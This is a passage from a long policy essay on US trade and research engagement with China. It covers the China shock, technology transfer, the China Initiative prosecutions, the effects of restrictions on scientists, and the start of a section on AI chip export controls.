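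American consumers gained a lot from trade with China. Jaravel and Sager (2019), in *What are the Price Effects of Trade?*, estimated that when China's share of an American market rose by one percentage point, prices fell by 1.91 percent, mainly because domestic producers cut their profit margins. In a summary for the LSE, they put the average household's gain in purchasing power at $1,500 a year between 2000 and 2007. Their estimated price effect is about ten times what standard trade models predict, so the $1,500 figure depends heavily on their method.

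Economists call the damage to American workers the "China shock". To measure it, they compare areas whose industries faced a lot of Chinese competition with areas whose industries faced little. Areas can lose factories for other reasons, so researchers also look at China's exports to other rich countries, which reflect changes in China more than changes in American demand. *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) estimated a net loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, in an economy with about 130 million jobs.

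Most economists had expected displaced workers to find new jobs or move away. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that in 2019, nearly a decade after the shock levelled off, the hardest-hit areas still had lower incomes and a smaller share of people in work. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, then followed individual workers and found that the same areas had more than replaced the lost jobs after 2010. Both results can be true because few people had left, and new workers, often women, graduates or immigrants, took jobs in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics. Many former factory workers stayed in the area without work or in worse-paid jobs.

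A democracy could trade with China without losing as many jobs as the United States did. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer factory jobs because they sold much more to China. In Japan, areas whose industries faced growing Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because their factories used Chinese components.

Jaravel and Sager calculate that American consumers gained about $400,000 for each job lost. The winners could therefore have compensated the losers generously, but they mostly did not, and trade with China lost political support. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, first called for an end to permanent normal trade relations (Tang, *Congressional panel urges toughing the US-China trade relationship*, 2024). In November 2026 Senator Tammy Baldwin announced a bill to end them (IANS, *US Senator proposes ending China's normal trade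 status, raising import tariffs*, 2026). The bill would probably do little for the workers who lost out, since research reviewed by Autor and colleagues (2025) finds that tariffs have not brought jobs back to the areas that lost them.

### China's record on international rules

China changed many laws to join the WTO. Its average tariff has fallen from 15.3 percent to 7.3 percent, and its central government reviewed more than 2,300 laws and regulations around 2001, according to 范 (2026), in *中国入世25周年*, an anniversary article in the state magazine China Today. China has also usually responded when it lost a WTO case. In 2018, James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free trade, examined 22 completed complaints against China and found that it had taken some step to open its market in all but one.

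The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) takes a much harsher view, complaining that after 23 years as a WTO member China still had a "state-directed, non-market approach" to trade (USTR, 2025). But in an earlier report, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says* summarises, USTR attributed the "vast majority" of the harm to this approach and not to breaches of WTO rules. China can therefore have a fair record of obeying the rules and still disappoint the people who negotiated them, because the rules barely cover how a government directs banks and state companies to favour certain industries.

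The binding review that Clinton promised has also broken down, mainly because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body. That body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can now avoid a final ruling by appealing.

In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston revisits six areas in which Clinton said in 1997 that engagement would draw China into international institutions. Johnston sees progress on security partnerships, trade, arms control, the environment, and work against terrorism and crime, but not on human rights.

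This is weak evidence that trade moderated China. China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the ban on nuclear tests in 1996, well before it entered the WTO. Since Johnston wrote, it has also expanded its nuclear forces quickly. The Pentagon estimated that it had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. The build-up does not break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets no limit on China's arsenal, but Barshefsky's listeners would hardly have expected it from a country cooperating on arms control.

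### How technology moved to China

Foreign companies brought much of the technology themselves. In some industries China allowed them in only through a joint venture, a company they co-owned with a Chinese partner. From 1994 a foreign carmaker could own at most half of its Chinese factory, a limit that China did not fully lift until 2022. The partner's engineers worked with the foreign company's designs every day, and they could take what they learned to another employer.

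The government could also use its purchases to obtain foreign technology. In 2004 China's railway ministry invited foreign companies to bid for fast trains on condition that they share their designs with Chinese manufacturers. Japan's Kawasaki and its partners won an order for 60 trains. They delivered three complete and six as kits, and a Chinese company, Sifang, built the other 51. Germany's Siemens asked for more money than the ministry would pay, lost the first round and accepted lower terms the following year. Within about a decade Sifang's parent company was part of the world's largest trainmaker.

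Companies agreed to such terms even though they were helping a future competitor, and a simple game shows why. Suppose two foreign companies compete for Chinese orders worth 10. If both refuse to share their designs, they split the orders and earn 5 each. If only one agrees to share, it wins all 10. But once either shares its designs, a Chinese competitor appears and costs each company 4 in later sales.

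| | Other company refuses | Other company shares |
|---|---|---|
| This company refuses | 5 | −4 |
| This company shares | 6 | 1 |

Each company earns more by sharing, whatever the other does, so both share and end up with 1 instead of 5. Voluntary signing therefore does not show that the deals were good for the companies as a group or for their countries. But if only one government had banned such deals, the orders would have gone to the other country's company. The United States could not have kept high-speed trains out of China on its own, because the designs came from Japan and Europe.

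Surveys suggest that a substantial minority of companies felt pressure to hand over technology. In 2017, 19 percent of the US-China Business Council's members reported being asked to transfer technology in the previous three years. In 2019, 20 percent of the members of the European Chamber of Commerce in China said they had felt compelled to do so, twice the share two years earlier. The true figures may be higher, because companies fear offending Chinese officials. The reported figures may also include ordinary bargaining by Chinese partners as well as demands from the state.

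The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) concluded after an investigation in 2017 and 2018 that Chinese officials used ownership limits and licensing reviews to press companies for technology. Officials often made these demands orally. China had promised when it joined the WTO not to make technology transfer a condition of investment, so a written demand would have been evidence of a breach. USTR also objected to state-backed takeovers and computer hacking, and its investigation became the legal basis for President Trump's first tariffs on China. A Chinese law in force since 2020 forbids officials to force technology transfers, but USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) still lists the practice as a concern.

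Forced transfer may have mattered less than the dispute over it suggests. The economists Jie Bai, Panle Jia Barwick, Shengmao Cao and Shanjun Li studied the quality of Chinese cars and found that local manufacturers tended to pick up their foreign partners' particular strengths, but that most of the improvement came from other causes. Manufacturers also learned through shared suppliers and through workers who changed jobs, neither of which depended on joint ownership. If they are right, China's car industry would still have learned a great deal from foreign factories in China even if Washington had ended every forced joint venture.

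Students also brought knowledge back to China. The Chinese education ministry counted 4.9 million people who had finished their studies abroad between 1978 and 2019, of whom 4.2 million had returned. Most were not engineers, but a few had a large effect on Chinese industry. Shi Zhengrong earned a doctorate in solar cells at the University of New South Wales in Australia and founded Suntech in Wuxi, China, in 2001. Suntech became one of the world's largest makers of solar panels and helped start an industry that China now dominates.

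All this supports the claim that engagement transfers technology to a rival, and espionage added to the transfer. Unlike most Soviet civilian factories, Chinese companies improved on what they learned and sold the results abroad. Other countries gained too, since foreign companies earned profits in China and the world got cheap solar panels. But a government that cared mostly about its technological lead over China would have had good reason to object.

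### Growth without political opening

The internet spread in China as Clinton had predicted, but Beijing learned to control it. China had about 9 million internet addresses when he spoke and now has more than 1.1 billion internet users. In Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), Jennifer Lind describes how the Communist Party's censors often slow access to unwelcome material instead of banning it, and how they bury critical views under other content.

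China's politics became more restrictive after Xi Jinping took power in 2012. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. The authorities interned very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and in 2020 imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, lowered China's score from 15 in 2017 to 9 in 2021. In his 2000 speech Clinton had quoted Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, who thought WTO membership offered the best long-term hope for China. In 2021 a Hong Kong court gave Lee a suspended prison sentence for his part in a peaceful march.

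The hope that China would open politically had some basis. In *The United States, China, and Democracy*, the political scientist Joseph Nye notes that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies as their income per person approached $10,000. China passed that level in 2019, at current prices, while its government was tightening political control. Nye concludes that if growth does encourage liberalisation, it may take half a century or more. That could be true, but a government can't plan around a theory that gives so little idea of when change will come.

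Clinton also expected change because he believed that innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand" in a knowledge economy. The political scientist Samuel Huntington called the problem this poses for autocrats the "king's dilemma". A ruler who keeps tight control holds back innovation and growth, but may lose power by loosening it. Many observers therefore expected China either to open up or to stagnate.

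Lind argues that China managed to innovate while the party kept firm political control, an approach she calls smart authoritarianism. The party let private companies, universities and some media operate under its supervision. It spent heavily on education, welcomed foreign investors and let scientists and students travel. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan. The index measures inputs such as research spending as well as results, so China's sales of electric cars and batteries are probably better evidence that it can innovate.

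Lind's account undermines the belief that only democracies can lead in technology, but it fits the weaker claim that openness helps. China gained from foreign ideas and investment because its leaders allowed them in. Xi's tighter control may yet damage the economy, and Lind acknowledges that China has an ageing population, heavy debts and innovations that have not clearly raised productivity. She still thinks other governments should plan for a strong China. For supporters of restriction, this means that a democracy cannot simply wait for an autocratic rival to stagnate, and that the rival may be able to get around restrictions by inventing its own technology.

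### Whether engagement failed

In 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had worked on foreign policy in the Obama administration, argued in Foreign Affairs that American policy toward China had rested on false hopes. "Diplomatic and commercial engagement have not brought political and economic openness," they wrote. They thought that both supporters of trade and hawks who relied on military strength had long overestimated the United States' power to determine China's course. They wanted Washington to concentrate on its own strength and its allies instead of trying either to transform China or to isolate and weaken it.

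Johnston replies that critics have misdescribed what engagement was for. He finds that officials expected trade to make Chinese society more liberal, but seldom said it would make the party more liberal too. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told senators that progress on human rights would be "gradual, at best" and was "by no means inevitable". Officials who worked on China policy recalled that human rights were a low priority in practice. Johnston adds that Chinese society did become more liberal in some ways, citing surveys that find young, educated city dwellers and people with foreign contacts tend to be less nationalistic. But people with liberal views may also be more likely to seek out foreign contacts.

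Johnston is right that officials usually hedged, but Clinton said in 1997 that the growth of liberty in China was "inevitable", comparing it to the fall of the Berlin Wall. He also made political change a large part of his case to Congress. Some people doubted him at the time or soon after. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) reports that the journalist James Mann asked in a 2007 book what would happen if China became rich and fully integrated into the world economy but remained a one-party state.

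Whatever officials promised, the claim that trade ties give influence over China has to be judged by their effects. They did not stop China from tightening repression at home or building military bases in the South China Sea. They may have made it more cooperative on trade and climate change, and more careful about actions that would endanger its exports, but that is much less than Clinton hoped for.

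Any account of what would have happened without engagement is a guess. Johnston says critics assume that the United States would have begun balancing Chinese power twenty years earlier and would be safer today. He thinks it could just as well have faced a poorer but more hostile nuclear-armed China that put more pressure on Taiwan and helped Iran and North Korea with their nuclear programmes. A vote against permanent trade relations would not have isolated China, which could still have joined the WTO and traded with Europe and Japan. To slow China's growth much, Washington would have needed help from its allies, who had no wish to give it in 2000.

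### Self-censorship for access to China

Supporters of restriction argue from values too. Trade can limit free speech inside a democracy, because a company or university that depends on China may silence its own people to keep Beijing's favour.

In January 2018 the hotel company Marriott sent customers a survey that listed Tibet, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as countries. The authorities in Shanghai made Marriott shut down its Chinese website for a week, and the company apologised. It also dismissed Roy Jones, an American employee in Omaha, Nebraska, for offending the Chinese government by using the company's account to "like" a Tibetan group's post about the survey.

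In August 2017 Cambridge University Press blocked readers in China from more than 300 articles and reviews in its journal The China Quarterly, on subjects such as Tibet and the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A Chinese import agency had asked the publisher to remove them, and the publisher feared that its other books and journals would become unavailable in China if it refused. Scholars protested and threatened a boycott, and the publisher restored the articles within days.

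The publisher's reversal suggests that a free society can notice self-censorship and correct it, which is one reply to the argument. But people can correct self-censorship only when they can see it. PEN America, an organisation that defends writers, reported in 2020 that Hollywood studios avoided subjects such as Tibet in advance to keep their films eligible for release in China, and the public cannot organise a boycott over a film that no studio proposed.

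Another reply is that export controls would not have helped, because neither case involved sensitive technology. A ban on selling chips to China would not protect a hotel worker in Nebraska. To remove the pressure, a government would have to keep hotels, publishers and film studios out of China, which would itself restrict the exchange of ideas.

Nye suggests, more narrowly, that when China punishes a country for political reasons, as it did Norway and Australia, other democracies should open their markets to the exports that country has lost. Companies could use similar help. A hotel chain that refuses to apologise may lose its Chinese business to a competitor that gives in, much as Siemens lost its first bid for the trains. If American law forbade companies to punish employees for political speech at Beijing's request, no American competitor could gain by giving in. Such a law would protect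 free speech and leave trade with China open, though foreign hotel chains could still take the business.

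## Openness in American science, 1982–2026

American universities have taught and hired Chinese scientists since the two countries restored diplomatic relations in 1979, so keeping research from China means restricting people and ideas as well as goods. This is the main test of the values claim, that restriction erodes the free exchange and equal treatment that give a democracy its advantage. The government first considered restricting research out of concern about the Soviet Union, and decided to leave most of it open. Since 2018 it has been partly reversing that decision.

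### The Corson panel and "security by accomplishment"

In 1982 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied whether open research was helping the Soviet Union build weapons. The panel, led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, published its findings as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network abroad to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and said it exploited scholars' dislike of regulation, among other weaknesses. According to the National Academies, the government had already told some university researchers in microelectronics that export controls applied to their results, made scientists withdraw papers from international meetings at short notice, and asked universities to help keep track of foreign students.

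The panel received secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It concluded that much American technology had reached the Soviet military, but that very little had leaked through universities or open scientific exchange. None of the well-documented serious losses involved open communication between scientists. Most of the reported abuses were minor, such as visitors from the Soviet bloc studying subjects outside their agreed field or spending a suspicious amount of time in the library.

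The National Academies admitted that this evidence was incomplete. The intelligence agencies had begun to study the problem systematically only in late 1981. To prove a serious loss, an analyst would have to trace a piece of know-how from an American laboratory to a particular Soviet weapon. The agencies worried most about what a visitor learns by working in a laboratory for months, since much of it is never published. They also expected the Soviet Union to try harder to acquire technology at universities as the United States closed other channels.

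Even so, the panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy". In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists has reprinted, it argued that American security depends in the long run on vigorous research, which openness helps to sustain. Controls would slow American scientists too, because they find errors and new ideas by reading and criticising one another's work. A country that keeps making discoveries can let a slower rival read its journals. This was a reasonable risk against the Soviet Union, whose civilian factories took years to put new technology to use. The risk is greater against a rival that can apply what it reads as quickly as American companies can.

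The panel would have left university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these tests:

- The technology is developing quickly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries that guard it equally well.

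Research on manufacturing advanced chips might pass all four tests. In such cases the panel would have let the government bar citizens of certain countries from projects it paid for, but not from lecture courses. It would also have let officials take 60 days to suggest changes to a paper before publication. The panel said the government should consider classifying research that would clearly lead to military products soon.

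President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and an agency that needs to control federally funded work should classify it. The directive has no equivalent of the panel's middle category, so in principle research is either classified or unrestricted, but it allows restrictions under existing statutes, including export-control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, soon warned of a loophole.

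Later presidents kept the directive. E. William Colglazier, a former science adviser to the secretary of state, says this openness helped American universities attract foreign talent. In *The Precarious Balance Between Research Openness and Security*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2023, he argued against changing any of the directive's wording. He worried that officials would create many new categories of unclassified but controlled research.

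### Espionage and the China Initiative

China's government and companies have stolen a lot of American technology. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 publicly reported incidents, 74 percent of them between 2010 and 2020, though part of the increase may reflect better reporting. In one of the earliest, three people set up a joint venture with a Beijing telecoms company to exploit trade secrets stolen from the American firm Lucent. In 2003 hackers took data on nuclear weapons tests and stealth aircraft from a naval weapons station. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes another method, technology transfer disguised as collaboration, which is harder to police.

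In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to coordinate its response. It had some clear successes. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. But prosecutors also charged university scientists, usually with hiding Chinese jobs or grants from the American agencies that funded them.

MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the China Initiative, with about 150 defendants, according to Denis Simon's Quincy Institute paper, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026). Only 19 of the cases included charges of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. About a third of the 77 cases had led to convictions by 2021, but that figure understates prosecutors' success because some cases were unfinished and some defendants were in China. Of the defendants, 88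 percent were of Chinese ancestry.

The best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, who had headed Harvard's chemistry department. He had a contract with a university in Wuhan that offered him up to $50,000 a month. In December 2021 a jury found him guilty of tax offences and of lying to investigators about his Chinese ties. Prosecutors did not charge him with spying. He has since taken a job in Shenzhen.

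Several other prosecutions failed. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was the first academic to go on trial. The jury could not agree, and the judge later acquitted him. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* describes how the prosecution had relied on false evidence. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose the ties in question. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, but judges had thrown out every count by 2024. Freedom House reports that Tao borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars for his legal fees from relatives in China and members of his church.

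Prosecutors may have been readier to charge Chinese scientists on weak evidence. The lawyer Andrew Kim studied economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. According to MIT Technology Review, Kim found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted. The higher rate of charges does not prove bias, because Chinese Americans might have been committing more espionage than before, as Kim had acknowledged in an earlier article, *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*. But more espionage would not explain the lower conviction rate.

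Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), the speech announcing the decision, he said that genuine security concerns had driven the Justice Department's work and that the threat from China's government was still growing. But he said that grouping cases under the initiative's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also took seriously academics' concern that the prosecutions could frighten scientists and so damage American research. His division would supervise future cases against academics and consider whether the accused had meant to deceive and whether the deception mattered to national security.

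The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began its own inquiries into undisclosed foreign ties in 2018 and conducted them mostly in private. By June 2020, 54 scientists had resigned or lost their jobs, and 93 percent of the cases involved Chinese funding, according to Inside Higher Ed. Science's *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe* reports that the agency had identified 399 scientists "of possible concern". It had found problems with 63 percent and cleared 19 percent, and the other cases were still open. The number who lost their jobs later rose above 100. In *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (2026), Valdez, Runko and colleagues count allegations against 721 scientists since 2017. In 273 of these cases, the NIH contacted the scientist's institution.

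The NIH figures show that undisclosed ties were common among the scientists the agency investigated. A funding agency has good reasons to ask about such ties, since it might otherwise pay for work that another government has already funded, or pay a full-time salary to someone with a second job abroad. But a scientist who hides a grant is not necessarily a spy, and disclosure rules can address these problems without treating people differently by ancestry.

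### What the investigations did to research

The best evidence on the wider damage comes from *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026), by Li, Ma and colleagues. It follows 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013, and compares them with 13,685 matched scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups looked alike before 2019.

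After that, annual federal funding for the scientists with Chinese co-authors fell 17.5 percent relative to funding for the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the others. People of Asian descent made up 56 percent of the group with Chinese co-authors but 64 percent of those who stopped.

Many of these scientists changed research topics. Gang Chen, for instance, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. On average, those who switched lost no significant federal funding relative to the comparison group, while those who kept their old topics did. But switching did not protect younger scientists, people of Asian descent, or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronics. It also harms science, because researchers who move into a new field tend to produce less-cited work.

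Li and colleagues cannot fully separate the effect of the investigations from that of other events, such as the pandemic, which cut off travel to China for longer than travel to most countries. The funding figures also don't show whether agencies rejected these scientists' applications or the scientists stopped applying. A supporter of restriction might welcome some of the result if it means that fewer people are working with China on sensitive electronics, but a policy that pushes these scientists out of American research altogether is harder to defend.

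Ruixue Jia and other economists and political scientists studied how life scientists fared after the NIH inquiries began. They too found that those with past collaborators in China did worse than similar scientists with collaborators elsewhere, measured by citations to their new papers.

Surveys suggest that the fear spread well beyond the people under investigation. In one conducted with the Committee of 100, 42 percent of scientists of Chinese descent felt that the US government had racially profiled them, compared with about 9 percent of other scientists. In the winter of 2021–22, Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese origin. Of these, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those with experience of federal grants now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped with the survey,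 so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Yet 89 percent of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

Simon cites Stanford research showing that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 percent after 2018, and that two thirds of those who left went to China. Better pay and laboratories in China must explain part of this, since Chinese research spending has caught up with American spending. American policy and Chinese money probably reinforced each other, because scientists who are afraid of the FBI are more likely to be tempted by a generous offer from Shanghai.

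### Students and AI researchers

The number of Chinese students in the United States peaked at about 372,000 in 2019 and fell 29 percent to about 266,000 in the 2024–25 academic year, when about 41 percent of them were studying engineering, mathematics or computer science. The pandemic, the cost of American degrees and the improvement of Chinese universities all contributed to the fall. American policy has also been unpredictable. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", and three months later President Trump said the country would take 600,000 Chinese students.

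Most Chinese scientists who earn American doctorates stay. Of those who graduated in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019, 83 percent were still in the United States in 2023. Simon therefore thinks it is misleading to say that America "trained China's talent". American universities and companies got most of the benefit, including years of work by students who later went home.

The balance has shifted faster in AI. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 47 percent of them in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Among those working in the United States, slightly more had first degrees from China than from America. But the share of the whole group working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent over the same three years.

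The change came more from people who never left China than from Chinese researchers leaving America. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment looked up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Scholars at Stanford's Hoover Institution checked the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad. Refusing visas would not have kept American training from that group, who had none, but it could have kept many of the 87 out of American laboratories.

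Suppose American universities admit 100 Chinese doctoral students and 83 stay in the United States after graduating. China gets 17 scientists with American doctorates. If a ban keeps all 100 out, some will train in Britain or Canada and others in China. If those who end up working in China are only 70 percent as productive as they would have been with an American doctorate, the ban leaves China worse off only if it gets fewer than about 24 of the 100 (24 × 0.7 is about 17), while the United States loses all 83. The example leaves out theft, so a supporter of the ban would have to show that theft by students does more damage than losing the 83.

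### How much China depends on American science

Restrictions on research can slow China only if Chinese inventors need American science. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) set out to measure that need for all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China. Counting the scientific papers that the patents cite would be unreliable, because the citations favour papers in Chinese and are scarce before 2010. Chinese patents also filed in America or Europe have better citations, but only 1 percent of the patents are filed there.

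Chen and Esposito matched phrases instead. They searched machine translations of each patent's title and abstract for scientific terms, using a dictionary of 27 million phrases from published papers. They then looked for earlier papers that used the same phrase, divided the credit equally among them, and assigned each paper's share to the country where its last author worked. If a patent contains the phrase "copper redox", for instance, and four of the 10 earlier papers that used it came from China and two from the United States, China gets 40 percent of the credit and the United States 20 percent. This method linked 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers.

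China's share of the linked science rose from 1 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 percent. China moved ahead in 2021. The result held when Chen and Esposito counted only papers in leading journals. China's lead was larger for combinations of four or more phrases, which identify more specialised knowledge.

| Share of linked phrases in Chinese patents, 2025 | China | United States |
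|---|---|---|
| All papers | 26% | 17% |
| Papers in leading journals | 27% | 22% |
| Combinations of four or more phrases | 41% | 12% |
| Technologies critical to US security | 24% | 18% |
| Country that first used the phrase, if over 10 years old | 3% | 41% |
| Country that first used the phrase, if newer | 46% | 12% |

Of the 11 technologies the US government treats as critical, the United States still led in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing, though by small and shrinking margins. China led in the other eight, including AI and semiconductors.

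This method's biggest weakness is that it cannot show what an inventor read. If Chinese laboratories publish 10 more papers containing "copper redox", China's share of the credit rises from 40 to 70 percent, even if the inventor learned the idea from one of the American papers. China's output of papers has grown enormously, so its share would have risen even if inventors had not changed what they read.

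Chen and Esposito partly answer this by checking which country used each phrase first. Most phrases in Chinese patents are old, and the United States still used the older ones first far more often than China did. But those ideas have been in print for over a decade, so a new restriction cannot withhold them. A restriction might still keep newer ideas from a rival, but China now produces nearly half of the newer ones it uses. Its share of first uses among newer phrases rose from 7 percent in 2000 to 46 percent in 2025.

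The study also misses the newest science behind the latest patents, because its phrase dictionary ends in 2023 and its collection of papers dates from January 2024. China's "self-reliance" is only partial, since about three quarters of the linked science in 2025 still came from outside China, most of it from countries other than the United States. An American restriction that Europe and Japan did not join would leave China with access to most of its foreign science.

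Inventors also need more than published papers. China was ahead in semiconductor science by this measure, yet its factories still trail Taiwan's in making the most advanced chips. They mainly lack machines and production experience, which do not appear in journal abstracts. Chen and Esposito's results are therefore good evidence against restricting published science, but they do little to show whether controls on chipmaking equipment work.

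*Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how earlier friction affected cross-border patent applications in about 39,000 fields of technology between 2015 and 2020. It found no significant fall overall but large falls in some fields, particularly those that draw heavily on basic science and where China was close behind the United States. Companies file patents abroad partly to protect their sales there, so the falls may reflect lost business as well as lost exchange of knowledge.

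### How much America depends on foreign science

The United States needs other countries' science too. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (Esposito, 2026) traced the shortest citation chain from each of about 360,000 papers funded by the National Science Foundation to a later American patent filing. American authors wrote 83 percent of the papers at the start of the chains, and inventors in the United States produced 62 percent of the patents at the end, but 56 percent of the papers in between came from abroad. The gene-editing tool CRISPR followed such a route. American researchers did early work on cataloguing genomes. Scientists in Spain, France and the Netherlands developed many of the ideas, and laboratories around San Francisco and Boston turned them into patented technology.

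Esposito then simulated barriers by randomly deleting citations that crossed the American border and letting each chain reconnect by another route if it could. A chain that crosses the border twice has an 81 percent chance of surviving intact if one in ten of these citations is deleted, but only a 25 percent chance if half are. Deleting half of them left 11 percent fewer chains ending in patents by inventors in the United States and 7 percent fewer ending in patents by inventors elsewhere. Deleting all of them raised the American loss to 16 percent, and the country needed about twice as much research of its own for each surviving chain.

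These figures probably overstate the harm from cutting ties with China alone, because Esposito removed links with every foreign country. Scientists who lost one source might also find another that does not appear in old citations. When he deleted only 10 percent of the links, the number of chains ending in American patents rose slightly, because some that would have ended abroad ended in the United States instead. The simulation is therefore an argument against broad barriers, but only a weak one against narrow barriers.

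### A ban on joint research, or "smart openness"

Some members of Congress want to go much further than the China Initiative did. In May 2026 Senator Jim Banks and Representative John Moolenaar introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, and the journal Science reported that lawmakers were proposing to ban all research collaboration between the United States and China.

Supporters of a ban argue that milder rules have failed. In September 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which Moolenaar chairs, counted about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that had Pentagon support and Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions linked to China's military research. If the Pentagon cannot keep its own money out of such projects, universities can hardly be expected to judge thousands of Chinese partners one by one. Even an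 honest partner may have to pass on what it learns, because Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to assist the intelligence services. Joint work also gives the partner the hands-on know-how that worried intelligence agencies in 1982.

A ban might be fairer than the China Initiative, since it would apply to every American scientist and nobody would face prison because a prosecutor misunderstood a disclosure form. But in practice, scientists born in China would lose the most, because they have the most colleagues there.

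A ban would do nothing about hacking or theft by company employees, and Chinese scientists could still read American journals. It would also cut Americans off from a country that now produces many new ideas. Wider bans, on Chinese students or immigrants, would exclude many innocent people and still miss many spies. The Cato Institute identified 1,485 people who spied in the United States for any country between 1990 and 2019, and 583 of them were native-born. It concluded that the danger did not justify a ban on travel and immigration from China, but that the government should keep excluding suspected spies.

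Simon calls his alternative "smart openness". Education and fundamental research would stay open by default, with safeguards for a published list of sensitive areas, such as advanced chip manufacturing and military uses of AI. Officials would assess each project's risks and treat a scientist's nationality as one factor among several. The government would pay for the staff universities need to check their partners, because universities that cannot afford the checks tend to forbid harmless work as well. It would also make visas more predictable and help graduates stay.

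The best argument for this plan is that the United States gains more than China from the movement of scientists, as long as most of them want to stay in America. China is now competing for them and has introduced a "K visa" that makes it easier for foreign scientists and entrepreneurs to move there. A broad restriction would help China recruit people American universities have already trained.

Settling Washington's policy on Chinese researchers, even in favor of smart openness, would not remove every threat to American science. Ginexi (2026) told a House committee that federal agencies had a net loss of more than 4,000 scientists with doctorates between 2025 and January 2026. She also warned that a rule proposed by the White House budget office would make international cooperation harder in general.

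Simon's plan also depends on a good list of sensitive areas, and governments have found it hard to keep such lists short. The Corson panel's four tests could help. The last test would now rule out controls in many fields, because China is a source of the knowledge. Going by Chen and Esposito's figures, the strongest candidates for control are in quantum technology, biotechnology and high-performance computing, where American science still leads. These candidates would still have to pass the other three tests, and officials would need to review the list often because the American leads are shrinking.

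## AI chip controls and whether they slowed China

Chinese engineers can read nearly all published research on semiconductors, but China's factories still cannot make AI chips as good as Nvidia's. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to stop China from buying the best chips. Four years later, the leading Chinese AI models trail the leading American ones by only months, and both supporters and critics of the controls think this gap proves them right.

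### Why advanced chips are a chokepoint

Only a few companies can do each step of making an advanced AI chip. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, and its main competitors, such as AMD, are American too. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it relies on TSMC in Taiwan, the leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). TSMC depends on ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

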